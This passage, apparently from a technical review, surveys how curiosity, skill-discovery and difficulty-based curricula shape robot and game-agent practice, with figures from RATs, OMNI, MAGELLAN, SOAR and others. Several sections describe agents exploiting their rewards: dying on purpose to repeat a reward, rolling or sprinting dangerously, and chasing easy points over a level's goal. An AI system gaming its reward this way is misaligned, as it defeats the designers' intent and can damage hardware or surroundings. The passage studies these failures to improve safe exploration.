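The training method also made dying less of a deterrent. A learner normally counts future rewards only up to the end of a game, so when it dies it loses everything it could have earned afterward. Burda and colleagues instead counted future curiosity rewards past "game over". They compare the agent to a person attempting a difficult jump toward what may be a secret room. She would be too cautious if she treated a game over as the end of everything, since she loses only the time it takes to replay the beginning. Agents trained this way on curiosity alone explored more rooms. For the game's points, Burda and colleagues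 kept the usual method, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

This argument concerns simulated environments and depends on being able to start over, which a robot with a broken wrist can't do.

In their large-scale study of the same year, Burda and colleagues also let agents keep collecting curiosity rewards after death, and found that purely curious agents avoided dying. Dying returned the agent to the start of the game, which it had seen often enough to predict. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, losing the last life replaces a complicated pattern of remaining bricks with the familiar full wall. The two findings are compatible because an agent that keeps jumping over a skull earns more reward for novelty than one that dies or stands somewhere safe.

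A robot that pulls over a shelf faces an arrangement of objects it has never seen, so a novelty reward would reinforce pulling it over. The same kind of reward kept the game agents alive because dying returned them to a familiar scene, but on a real robot it could encourage accidents.

Games may also make curiosity look more effective than it is. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers are good at guiding players, which would explain why curious agents often score well without being rewarded for points. Offices and kitchens are not designed to guide a learner in this way.

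Curiosity also led to repetition. In their Atari experiments, Burda and colleagues compared their novelty bonus with one that rewards errors in predicting the next screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the second bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so when the agent stood near a doorway, no model could predict whether its next step would take it through. Crossing therefore kept earning the bonus. This agent averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for the agent with the novelty bonus.

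### More contact on a physical robot

Bucher, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration*, ran a curiosity-driven learner on a physical Baxter robot that reached for objects in a bin. One network predicted the video that a planned sequence of movements would produce, and another, the discriminator, learned to tell predicted video from real video. The robot carried out the plan whose predicted video the discriminator rated least realistic, because that prediction was probably wrong. Both networks had first trained on recordings from a different robot arm.

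The team collected 650 short sequences this way and another 650 with random movements. Under random movement, the gripper stayed near its starting point. The curious robot reached every corner of the bin and spent much of its time along the edges, where objects pile up and the walls block their motion. It also held an object for a larger share of the time.

Seeking contact with objects improves data collection, because contact is among the hardest things for a robot to predict and random movement produces little of it. A prediction model trained on the curious robot's data made smaller errors than one trained on random movement, especially when there was little data. But the robot did about equally well when it used either model to plan its movements.

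More contact also puts more load on the gripper and creates more chances to jam it against a wall. Bucher and colleagues report no damage, but they don't report measuring wear, and 650 sequences of 30 steps are too few to reveal it. Their experiment shows that curiosity can lead a physical robot to touch things more often, but not whether the extra contact was harmful.

### Legged robots that race and roll

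Unsupervised skill discovery teaches a robot many behaviors without anyone describing them. The controller gets an extra input, a short list of numbers that represents a skill, and earns a reward when another network can infer those numbers from the robot's movement. Different inputs should therefore lead to different behaviors.

Some methods reward a robot for learning skills that a second network can tell apart, but the differences between those skills can be tiny. In simulations of a four-legged robot, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Constrained Skill Discovery* that several of these methods learned skills that changed only joint positions or moved the body less than a meter. The skills were similar in the way that fifty differently worded tasks are similar if they all need the same motion.

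Later methods also reward distance, and their robots have the opposite problem. In the same simulations, two of these methods, LSD and METRA, produced almost nothing but fast running. Atanassov and colleagues say that most robot hardware can't safely use such aggressive motions.

The older reward causes this because, simplified to one direction, it multiplies the distance traveled by the target distance that the skill specifies. If the target is 1 meter, moving 1 meter earns 1 and moving 3 meters earns 3, so the robot always does best by going as far as it can. Atanassov and colleagues instead reward the robot for matching the target. Their reward is 1/(1 + σe), where e is the squared gap between the target and actual distances and σ is a scaling factor. With the same target and σ set to 1, moving 1 meter earns 1 and moving 3 meters earns 0.2. The real method measures movement in a space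 that the robot learns during training, but the incentive is the same.

With this change, the simulated robot learned slow skills as well as fast ones. The team then transferred the controller to a physical ANYmal, a four-legged robot, which walked to two targets in turn and stopped at each. In simulation, a robot trained with LSD kept overshooting its target.

Besides changing the formula, the team added rewards for saving energy, moving smoothly and keeping the body level, and a penalty for unwanted contact. They say that the robot learns varied skills without these terms, but that in practice the terms discourage it from traveling much farther than a skill requires, which the formula alone would allow. The test on the ANYmal combined the new formula with the added terms, so it is unclear from that test how much of the safety came from the formula.

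Rolling is another result of rewarding distance. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a simulated four-legged robot trained with METRA mostly got around by rolling. They note that rolling or flipping over could damage a physical robot. In another test, they labeled the left side of the simulated world hazardous, though nothing happened to robots that went there. METRA's robots spread across both sides.

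A remedy called DoDont uses eight short videos, four of desirable behavior and four of behavior to avoid. A network learns to tell the two groups apart and gives each movement a value near 1 if it resembles the good examples and near 0 if it resembles the bad ones. The system then multiplies the curiosity reward by this value. A novel roll receives almost no reward because its value is close to zero.

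In simulation, robots trained this way ran upright, avoided rolling and flipping, and stayed mostly on the safe side. They also ran in directions that the videos didn't show. Kim and colleagues tested several variations:

- With only good examples, the robot failed to learn the desired behavior properly, so the bad examples mattered.
- Adding the network's value to the curiosity reward worked less well than multiplying, at every weight they tried.
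- A hand-written reward did better than the videos at avoiding the hazardous side, where the rule was simple.
- A hand-written reward for running, minus a penalty for flipping or rolling, failed on a simulated cheetah, because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty.

Two older methods that combine variety with a task reward were safe but useless because their robots stood upright near the starting point and barely moved.

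All of this took place in simulation, and the videos came from the same simulated worlds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such footage is hard to get for real robots. Someone would have to film a robot rolling over, or generate a convincing video of it, before the robot could learn to avoid it. The network can also recognize only the kinds of danger that someone included.

Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the same pull toward unusual movement in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*. Their four-legged robots learn to crawl, climb, leap and jump off vertical walls, while a second optimization process adjusts how much they explore. The team transferred the result to a physical robot, which leapt across a gap. Jumping off walls would be an alarming skill for an office robot to teach itself, but it is valuable for a robot that has to cross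 rubble.

### People who followed a novelty score

AutoRT scored each robot attempt for visual novelty. A model turned the first and last images of the attempt into a list of numbers. AutoRT grouped earlier attempts into 1,000 clusters and gave a new attempt a higher score the farther it lay from the nearest cluster's center. The score did not depend on anything that happened between the two images.

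In Ahn and colleagues' pilot, supervisors tried to raise this score by rearranging rooms. No one had asked for the overturned bins, which were an easy way to make the pictures look different.

The score rose for new messes as well as new skills. Picking up a cup beside an overturned bin takes the same arm movement as picking it up beside an upright one, but the images differ, so the score rises. A curious learner has the same incentive, but here human supervisors chose how to respond to the score and could see when a room was becoming absurd. This wasn't drift in the strict sense, because people decided on every change, but the score determined the direction of those changes.

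Ahn and colleagues present the pilot as a success for quick feedback, and some of the clutter may well have made the data more useful. They don't compare policies trained on data from before and after the changes, and they don't say how many supervisors took part or whether anything went wrong. The evidence is anecdotal, but it is unusual in showing that even people with common sense can produce strange scenes when they are trying to raise a novelty score.

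### Hazards and learning progress

All of the hazardous behavior above came from agents rewarded for unfamiliar screens, prediction error or distance, rather than for learning progress. That doesn't make learning progress safe, because there has been less opportunity to see what it does over a long run. Burda and colleagues, in the Atari study, and Groth and colleagues both describe it as hard to put into practice, so large experiments have tended to use simpler rewards.

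In principle, a learner rewarded for its rate of improvement should lose interest in the skull once it has mastered the jump. Until then, the jump would earn it as much reward as any harmless skill that improves at the same rate. A dangerous skill that is slow to master would keep the learner near the danger for a long time.

### Teaching a curious hand to be gentle

An obvious remedy is to penalize the learner for harm. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using both a simulated and a physical Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand driven by tendons that wear out easily. They argue that capping the strength of the motors wouldn't work because some tasks, such as hammering a nail, need brief high force.

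The robot is penalized for impact, defined as the increase in force at a fingertip from one time step to the next. The penalty is small for light touches and rises steeply around 2 newtons. It is about 0.12 for an increase of 1 newton, 1 for an increase of 2, and almost 5 for an increase of 5. If a finger has to push with 20 newtons, reaching that force in a single step, a twentieth of a second, gives a penalty of 20. Building up to it over one second, in steps of 1 newton, gives a total penalty of about 2.4.

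Without the penalty, a simulated hand that was curious about its own movements hit things hard, with the largest impact in each attempt between 5 and 15 newtons. The penalty reduced this to between 0 and 5 newtons.

The penalty alone created a different problem. The team gave the hand a simple task, pressing a block with more than 5 newtons. A hand trained with only the task reward learned quickly but struck the block hard. A hand trained with both the reward and the penalty learned to touch nothing, because it was penalized many times before it first earned the reward. The penalty in the example of the glass on the table's edge was too small to move the dangerous task from the top of the list, but this one was strong enough to remove the useful behavior along with the harmful one.

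Huang and colleagues solved this with a curiosity reward based on the penalty itself. Five networks learn to predict the penalty that each movement will bring, and the hand earns the reward when the prediction is wrong. Because a violent blow could be surprising enough for the reward to outweigh the penalty, the system weights the surprise by how acceptable the penalty is. For a light touch, the reward for surprise replaces nearly all of the penalty, which encourages the hand to explore gentle contact. For a hard blow, the full penalty applies and surprise adds almost nothing, so the hand isn't encouraged to learn exactly how bad the blow is.

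In simulation, the hand with this reward learned to press the block as fast as the hand without a penalty, but with much smaller impacts. The team then made the block fragile, so that any impact above 3 newtons broke it and ended the attempt with a loss. The hand that earned only the task reward now failed completely, because it broke the block a few times and learned to leave it alone. Of the reward combinations the team tried, only curiosity about the penalty worked well on both versions of the task.

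The methods ranked in the same order when a physical hand pressed a foam block, with three runs per method. A standard curiosity method sometimes hit the block with more than 5 newtons of force and didn't learn the task consistently.

The evidence is good for a narrow problem. The experiments used one hand and one block, and fingertip sensors could measure the harm directly. Turning over a bowl may involve no hard impact, in which case this penalty would not discourage it. Huang and colleagues had to set the acceptable level of impact by hand because they had too little data on real damage to estimate it. Raising the tolerance for penalties makes a task easier to learn but leads to harder impacts.

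Another approach lets a separate safe policy take control from the learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes a physical four-legged robot that learned this way. It practiced an energy-saving gait for 45 minutes and a narrow, catwalk-like walk for 29 minutes without falling. It fell fewer than five times during 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. According to the paper, learning these skills without the safe policy would have damaged the robot.

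Those tasks were fixed in advance and the robot received no curiosity reward, so the safe policy never had to restrain a learner that got more reward for reaching unvisited states.

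## Experiments on aiming for intermediate difficulty

A reward for surprise or distance pulls a learner toward unfamiliar things, even ones it can't learn to handle. Other experiments steer practice toward activities where the learner is improving or succeeds only some of the time. The earliest of these experiments on robots came more than a decade before language models that write tasks.

### Robots that followed their own progress

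In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner put an AIBO, Sony's dog-shaped robot, on a play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot predicted what its sensors would record after each movement, and it favored kinds of movement where its predictions had recently been improving. During the run, it progressed from aimless movement to biting the first toy and hitting the other. The experiment showed that a robot could put its own activities in a sensible order, but because it measured progress in prediction, it did not show that the robot got better at any job a person might give it.

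Baranes and Oudeyer switched from measuring prediction to measuring competence in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013). Their robot chose a target, such as a position for its hand, tried to reach it and recorded how close it came. It then drew more targets from regions where those results were changing fastest. A robot can predict the effects of its movements well and still be unable to produce a chosen effect, so competence is closer to what a designer of practice tasks cares about.

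Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) note in *MAGELLAN* that later methods of this kind taught physical robots skills as complex as tool use in a few dozen hours. They add that such methods have worked mainly in small spaces with few dimensions, where the robot can divide the possible outcomes into regions and track each one. Tasks written as sentences are harder to divide this way.

### How RATs scores a task

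RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), the June 2026 system in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, uses novelty and intermediate difficulty as criteria for tasks that a language model writes. A team of language-model agents writes a program for each task, runs it on a simulated arm and diagnoses what went wrong. When an attempt succeeds, the system saves the program's useful functions in a skill library instead of updating a neural network, and then tracks each function's successes and failures.

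Before each round, the proposer gets the scene, a summary of the library and a record of recent tasks. It writes several candidates and lists the objects and skills that each one needs. Zhang and colleagues score a candidate as N × F, plus a retry bonus, minus a failure penalty:

- N is object-skill novelty. It averages 1/√(n+1) over every pairing of an object with a skill in the task, where n is the number of earlier attempts at that pairing.
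- F is 4r(1 − r), the usual score for intermediate difficulty, where r is the average estimated success rate of the skills that the task needs.

The estimate r therefore depends only on the skills a task uses, so lifting a sponge and lifting a wet bar of soap get the same r if both use the same lifting function.

RATs uses the Wilson lower bound, rather than the plain success rate, for r in its difficulty score. The bound is a statistical estimate of the lowest true success rate that is plausible given a short record. Zhang and colleagues use it to keep a rarely used skill from looking reliable after one lucky success.

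| Record of a skill | Plain success rate | Difficulty score from the plain rate | Wilson lower bound | Difficulty score in RATs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 5 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

With the plain success rate, a skill that worked on its only try would count as mastered and drop out of consideration. The lower bound prevents this, but it also mildly favors skills that already mostly work. Among skills used a dozen times, the top score goes to one that worked nine times, not six. This preference fades as the record grows. A skill that has always failed scores zero, which is lower than the 0.19 given to a skill missing from the library, for which the system assumes r = 0.05.

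The other two terms deal with failures. The penalty lowers the score of a task that closely matches a recent failure. The bonus goes to tasks from a retry bank, which holds failed tasks that had a plausible plan and a cause of failure the system could diagnose. The system can later propose simplified versions of these tasks, with a bonus that shrinks over time.

The prompt also favors easy tasks before any scoring. It asks the language model to play a child of three or four who will "see one object, reach for it, do ONE simple thing". For one of the two simulators, it also limits the target to a list of objects the arm picks up reliably. None of the scoring terms measures what a failed attempt might break, which does no harm in simulation.

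### Five candidates and a tissue box

Zhang and colleagues give the full record of one task choice, from round 15 of a run in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated homes. The camera showed a spray bottle, a black cloth, a tissue box, a toilet and a white cabinet with a partly open drawer. The system excluded the toilet because the arm couldn't reach it. The language model then proposed five tasks.

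| Candidate | Novelty N | Estimated success r | Difficulty F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the top drawer closed | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer farther open | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Lift the tissue box | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Pick up the cloth | none | none | none | Vetoed |

The system ruled out picking up the cloth because the simulator setup didn't support it. It chose the tissue box instead, since its lifting function had worked in 5 of 12 uses. The arm then failed to lift the box in four attempts. The failure exposed a problem with centering the grip, and the system drafted a new function to fix it.

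Every scored candidate had a novelty of 1.00, so novelty did not affect the choice, even though six of the previous ten tasks had also been lifts (of a lever, a sandal, a button, a toothpaste tube, a clothes iron and a videocassette). The novelty count treats lifting each new object as a new pairing, and the prompt forbids only repeating the same verb with the same target. One drawer candidate had nearly the same wording as a task the robot had completed within the last ten tasks. The failure penalty was also zero, although two of the six lifts had failed because the gripper was at the wrong height.

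Counting attempts by motion would have changed the result. Six earlier lifts would have reduced the novelty of another lift to 0.38 and its score from 0.62 to about 0.24. Opening a drawer, which the robot had tried in round 2, would have scored slightly higher, at about 0.25.

The estimates for the drawer look just as unreliable. The system based its 0.90 on preset success rates for the basic commands that open and close the gripper, and on a function that had closed one drawer once. Opening a gripper has little to do with opening a drawer. When Zhang and colleagues later tested the full system with everything it had learned, it completed 20% of the opening tasks. With r = 0.20, opening the drawer would have scored 0.64, slightly more than the tissue box.

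This is one choice out of fifty, and others went better. In round 25, the system chose to slide a shoe toward the robot, a task with a novelty of 1.00 and a difficulty score of 0.68. It succeeded on the second attempt, saved a sliding function and reused it five rounds later on a Bluetooth speaker. The 49 proposals on record cover seven kinds of interaction and more than 30 kinds of object, though pulling and lifting are the most common. Zhang and colleagues defend this variety of objects by arguing that pulling a drawer handle, dragging a flat tag and sliding a shoe are all horizontal motions but pose different problems of perception, grip and contact. The argument is reasonable for a system that saves code for gripping, but weaker if the robot is also meant to learn skills such as pouring or wiping.

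### What fifty rounds were worth

To test whether the practice helped, Zhang and colleagues gave the same basic agent, a single language model that writes robot programs, three versions of the skill library. One held only the starting functions. The other two also held skills RATs had saved, one from 50 rounds of random tasks and the other from 50 rounds of tasks chosen by its own proposer. The agent then tried 60 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, none of them used in practice, ten times each. It succeeded in 23.2% of attempts without practice, 24.7% after practice on random tasks and 32.3% after practice on the proposer's tasks.

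The 60 tasks fall into six sets of ten, and the averages hide a large difference between them.

| Library from | All six sets | Two object sets | Other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 23.2% | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| The proposer's tasks | 32.3% | 49.0% | 24.0% |

The proposer's advantage over random practice comes entirely from the object sets; random practice did about as well on the other four sets, which vary the goal or the layout. Every object task in LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-PRO modifies, is to pick up a grocery item and put it in a basket. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that a proposer aiming at new objects and intermediate difficulty made the agent much better at pick-and-place.

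The experiment also compares the whole proposer with random choice. It doesn't include a version that uses only novelty or only difficulty, so it can't show how much the 4r(1 − r) term contributed.

To roughly match the computing time used for practice, Zhang and colleagues gave the basic agent, without practice, 15 tries at revising its program during the test instead of ten. Its success rate rose only to 26.0%. Better execution helped more than practice did. With the full team of agents carrying out the tasks, the success rate was 36.3% without practice and 44.3% with practice on the proposer's tasks.

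In MolmoSpaces, practice raised the basic agent's average from 21.0% to 25.8%, but there was no random-practice version for comparison. Closing things rose from 36% to 62%. Picking things up fell from 23% to 14%, even though lifting was one of the two most common activities in the practice run. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the fall could be chance, but picking also got worse with the full team, from 45% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a saved skill can do harm when the agent uses it on a task it doesn't fit.

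The robot practiced only in simulation. The saved functions then helped a physical arm a little with cubes, raising its successes from 24 to 31 in 80 attempts. The improvement was clearer on two harder tasks, swapping cubes and closing a drawer, where successes rose from 2 to 15 in 60 attempts.

### Trivial variants

A learning-progress rule can get stuck on small variants of one skill. OMNI, from a different team also cited as Zhang and colleagues, measured how much this hurts performance in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The team labeled 15 of the game's tasks interesting. It then added 90 "boring" tasks that only changed a number, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. Agents trained for 100 million steps, with ten runs per method. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded 20% of the time.

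| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on the interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress, with a language model marking boring tasks | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Choosing tasks by learning progress worked much better than choosing them at random, which wasted practice time on impossible tasks. But the learning-progress agent learned only nine of the interesting tasks and about 46 of the repeats. Another agent learned about 68 of the repeats, even though its system almost never chose them. An agent that can find and collect wood needs little extra practice to collect five pieces, so the learning-progress agent gained almost nothing from the hours it spent on wood-counting tasks.

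The language model separated interesting tasks from boring ones nearly as well as a rule written with full knowledge of the answers. It also did so when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or reworded versions of them. However, the researchers had built in this distinction, and tasks in an office or a kitchen don't divide so clearly. In BabyAI, a harder grid world with 1,364 tasks, the three methods learned only one, four and eight tasks.

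OMNI's version of learning progress also includes a correction that would suit robots. An agent can often succeed at some tasks by luck, so a rule that favors low success rates gives them little practice early on, even though the agent hasn't learned them. OMNI therefore adjusts each task's success rate for the rate that random movements achieve.

### Thousands of impossible goals

Measuring progress on each task separately takes many attempts, and a language model can write tasks faster than any robot can attempt them. MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the agent's language model to predict, from the wording of a goal, how likely the agent is to succeed. It measures learning progress as the difference between the predictor's current estimate and the estimate from an older saved version. Goals with similar wording tend to get similar predictions, so one success also updates the estimates for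 related goals.

Gaven and colleagues tested it in a text-only world where an agent picks up objects and uses them to grow plants and animals. Most goals are impossible because the scene lacks something they require. Growing a lion, for example, requires water for the plants at the bottom of its food chain. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% needed only a grasp, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, so an agent choosing at random would get a carnivore goal about once in a thousand episodes.

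Over 500,000 episodes in each of eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made groups of goals to reach a 90% success rate in all four feasible categories. A method with such groups, including one for everything impossible, learned faster. On new goals, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracks each goal separately and 0.09 for the method with human groups. MAGELLAN's error for carnivores was 0.30. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals while the agent was making fast progress, MAGELLAN did about as well as the method with human groups, but it fell behind when the agent was making no progress.

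Even late in training, MAGELLAN picks one goal in five at random, so that it doesn't miss new opportunities. Because four in five goals are impossible, about 16% of all late episodes go to impossible goals. This takes little time in a text game, but 500,000 attempts would take Tether's arm about nine months of continuous work. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

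### Opponents and regret

A robot can also get goals of suitable difficulty from an opponent. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, trained a goal-setter called Alice and a learner called Bob. Alice sets each goal by moving the objects herself, so when Bob fails, he can learn from her movements as a demonstration. He can therefore learn from goals slightly beyond his ability, which a robot that learns only from its own successes could not do.

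Training produced a single policy that handled goals and objects it had not been trained on, including setting a table, stacking blocks and solving simple puzzles, without people designing the training goals. Plappert and colleagues' result is good evidence that a proposer can benefit from a learner's failures without drifting into trivial or impossible tasks. This evidence doesn't apply to a language model that only writes sentences, because a sentence doesn't demonstrate how to do the task.

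Some systems choose tasks by estimating regret, the learner's remaining room for improvement. *No Regrets* (2024) compared the scores that two common regret estimates gave to simulated levels with the agent's success rate p on each level and with learnability, p(1 − p). The scores followed the success rate and tracked learnability poorly, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Estimates meant to find the learner's weak spots were causing a drift toward easy tasks. Choosing levels directly by p(1 − p) often worked better.

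*No Regrets* also cites a proof that supports the simpler score. In two simple learning settings, the task with the highest p(1 − p) is also the one expected to bring the largest improvement in the next training step. The proof does not cover later steps.

### Getting easier without getting better

All these rules judge a task by the learner's own record, so a curriculum can score well while the learner gains nothing that anyone wants. It can keep cycling through tasks that are new and moderately hard but useless, or settle on the tasks where the learner improves fastest, which are usually the easiest.

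*Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas et al., 2026) shows how the second problem arises with a small example. A robot can reach a goal worth 1 point with one skill, or a goal worth 4 points with two other skills in a row. Each skill starts with a 10% success rate and gains 10 percentage points per practice episode, and the robot has 20 episodes. One episode on the single skill raises the expected score from 0.1 to 0.2, while one episode on either of the other two raises the longer route's expected score to only 0.08. A rule that looks one step ahead therefore practices the single skill.

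After nine episodes, the single skill works every time and 11 episodes remain. One more episode on either of the other two skills would still leave the longer route worth far less than 1 point, so under the rule no practice counts as an improvement, and the robot finishes with 1 point. Practicing each of the other two skills for nine episodes would have earned it 4 points.

The example is stronger evidence against shortsighted rules than against intermediate difficulty. All three skills start with the same difficulty score, 0.36. A robot following the difficulty score would practice one skill until it worked about 90% of the time and then move on. After 20 episodes, its expected score would be between 1.2 and 4, depending on how it broke ties. It would do better than the shortsighted rule by luck, since the difficulty score ignores what the skills are for.

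Vats and colleagues propose planning the whole practice budget at once. People supply a list of skills, what each one requires and achieves, and the value of each final result. The robot estimates how fast each skill improves, and an optimization program finds the division of practice that should make the most valuable plan achievable. They compared this method with four other rules on a simulated arm that could put an object in a top, middle or bottom drawer, worth 1, 2 and 4 points. The lower drawers are harder because the robot first has to learn to close the ones above.

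Their method chose the top drawer with 100 practice episodes, the middle one with 150 and the bottom one with 250. The competing rules chose the easiest drawer at every budget. One of these rules practices the skill expected to improve most, and another practices the skill that would most improve task performance in the next round. In a harder version with four objects and 22 skills, random practice beat the next-round rule because that rule gives no guidance when no single round of practice would help.

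A physical Franka arm then practiced making breakfast. It could learn to press a toaster lever, worth 1 point, or to open and close a microwave door for oatmeal, worth 2. With 30 episodes it learned to make toast, and with 60 it learned to make oatmeal. This is one of the few real-robot tests of a rule for choosing what to practice, and it is small. Vats and colleagues warn that the method needs rough advance estimates of how well each skill works. If the estimates are too optimistic, the robot may use up its practice episodes on a plan it can't finish learning.

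In RATs, the tasks apparently didn't become easy for the robot over time. Its recorded failures grew from 14 after ten rounds to 70 after fifty, which is 1.4 per round in both the first ten rounds and the remaining forty, while its skill library grew from 6 functions to 27. But the failure rate could also have stayed steady if the robot had moved from one object to the next without trying harder tasks, and the lifts before round 15 suggest that some of this happened.

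In a further OMNI experiment, GPT-4 wrote tasks for a simulated kitchen, and the system learned more tasks than two comparison methods did. Each method's count covered only tasks that had come up in its own training. GPT-4 suggested tasks such as picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine, while the comparison methods drew random sequences of up to ten steps. Part of OMNI's lead may come from having easier tasks to learn.

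### Ties to an outside goal

The replies to this objection all add something that the learner's own record doesn't contain. RATs adds 60 test tasks, but only after practice has ended, so they can show that a curriculum was useless but too late to correct it. Deliberate Practice adds the values that people give to final results.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* uses a language model's judgment. It shows that choosing the task that is improving fastest is best if three conditions all hold: every task matters equally, practicing one task doesn't immediately change performance on the others, and practice now doesn't change how much the robot learns from later practice. Household tasks violate all three. Opening a drawer may matter little on its own, but a robot has to do it to put a spoon away.

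*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* tested a method that asks a language model, before training starts, which tasks would help with which others, and raises the priority of tasks that help with others. The tests used 256 written goals in Craftax, a more complicated relative of Crafter. The gains were largest when the aim was a single target task, including some tasks on which learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. When all the goals counted, the gains were modest for a learner that could use only basic actions, and larger for one that could also use behaviors it had already learned. A robot with a skill library, like the one in RATs, resembles the learner that gained more.

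In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model writes new practice levels for Craftax, starting from earlier levels that the system selects by p(1 − p). A fixed 20% of training takes place in the full, unmodified game. This keeps practice from drifting away from what the agent is supposed to master, and it regularly updates the language model on the agent's performance in the full game. The agent's average score was 17% higher than that of the best competing method, and it sometimes won late-game fights that earlier methods never won. These gains come from the whole system, not the fixed share alone.

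Mitsides and colleagues also found a fault in the difficulty signal. The game gives points for simple things such as eating and collecting materials, and agents pursued these points and ignored the goal of the level. Their success rates were therefore low even on levels they might have managed, and the language model could not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent had neglected. The team fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's usual score in the full game. A robot arm that follows instructions has fewer chances to pursue easy points, but its success detector can cause a similar error, because a difficulty score will count any success the detector misses as a failure.

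Setting aside a fixed share of attempts for outside tasks is a bigger burden for a physical robot than for a game-playing agent. One-fifth of Tether's 1,946 attempts would be about 390. Comparing success rates between the first and second halves of those attempts would distinguish only changes of roughly ten percentage points or more from noise.

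## Experiments on attempt counts, quotas and duplicate removal

Difficulty scores need an accurate estimate of the robot's success rate, which takes many attempts. Simpler methods ignore difficulty and only spread attempts across tasks. They need a count of attempts or a way to compare task descriptions, so they are easy to add, and researchers have seldom tested them separately on robots.

### The task with the fewest attempts

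Each scene has a list of tasks, and SOAR chooses among those its vision-language model classifies as feasible. Zhou and colleagues treat this choice as a bandit problem in which the system tries to reduce its uncertainty about each task's success rate. A task's score is √(log(N+1)/(n+1)), where n is the number of earlier attempts at that task and N is the total number of earlier attempts at all currently feasible tasks. The robot attempts the task with the highest score.

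Suppose three tasks are feasible, and the robot has tried them 50, 10 and 2 times. Then N is 62, and the natural logarithm of 63 is 4.14.

| Earlier attempts n | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | √(4.14/51) | 0.29 |
| 10 | √(4.14/11) | 0.61 |
| 2 | √(4.14/3) | 1.18 |

The robot attempts the third task. N is the same for every feasible task, so the logarithm doesn't affect their order and the rule picks the feasible task with the fewest attempts. If all three tasks stayed feasible, the robot would make 88 attempts at the other two before the first task tied for the top score.

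The formula comes from the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which adds this bonus to each option's average reward so far and therefore comes to favor options with high average rewards. SOAR uses only the bonus, so a task that succeeded in all ten attempts gets the same score as one that failed in all ten.

In four of SOAR's ten scenes, the list contains only one task and its opposite, such as opening and closing a drawer. If the model reads the scene correctly, only one of the two is feasible at a time, so the attempt counts don't affect the choice. The robot has to repeat each task until it succeeds, so it practices the harder one more. For example, if it opens the drawer with a success rate of 0.2 and closes it with a rate of 0.8, it needs on average 5 attempts to open the drawer and 1.25 to close it, so 80% of its attempts go to opening.

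On longer lists, the count gives an equal share of attempts even to tasks the robot cannot do. SOAR's feasibility check tests only whether a task is still undone, so an impossible task always passes. If a list held one impossible task and one pair of opposite tasks that the robot always completed, a third of all attempts would go to the impossible task throughout the run. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by writing the lists themselves, but a proposer that writes tasks freely lacks this protection. An even split over Wei and colleagues' unchecked task list would waste about seven attempts in eight.

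Zhou and colleagues compared SOAR with other training methods and another kind of policy, but they report no run in which the robots chose tasks at random instead of by attempt count. Their experiments therefore don't show that the selection rule caused the doubling of the robots' success rate.

*RoboGene* (2026), which is unrelated to RoboGen, tests a similar idea as part of a larger system. It generates tasks for collecting robot training data, favoring the objects and skills that earlier tasks used least. The team trained the same robot policy on data from four sources, then adapted each version to five new two-armed tasks with 50 demonstrations per task. The version trained on RoboGene's tasks succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 38% for human-designed tasks, 36% for tasks from GPT-4o and 35% for tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half of the lead over human-designed tasks comes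 from one task, building with blocks, where the rates were 30% and 5%. RoboGene also uses a model to criticize and revise each draft, and it stores human-checked feedback from earlier attempts, so these figures do not measure the effect of counting alone.

*GRADUS* (2026), which trains software agents rather than robots, keeps a ledger of the actions and outcomes that its practice tasks have covered so far. An experiment that removed only this ledger showed that it mattered most for telecom customer service, where each action can have many outcomes. The paper credits the ledger with teaching agents not to skip a required diagnostic step. The system also needed to check whether the tasks could be done. The trained agent completed 65% of the telecom test tasks without any such check and 75% with all of the system's checks and repairs.

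### What a cap costs

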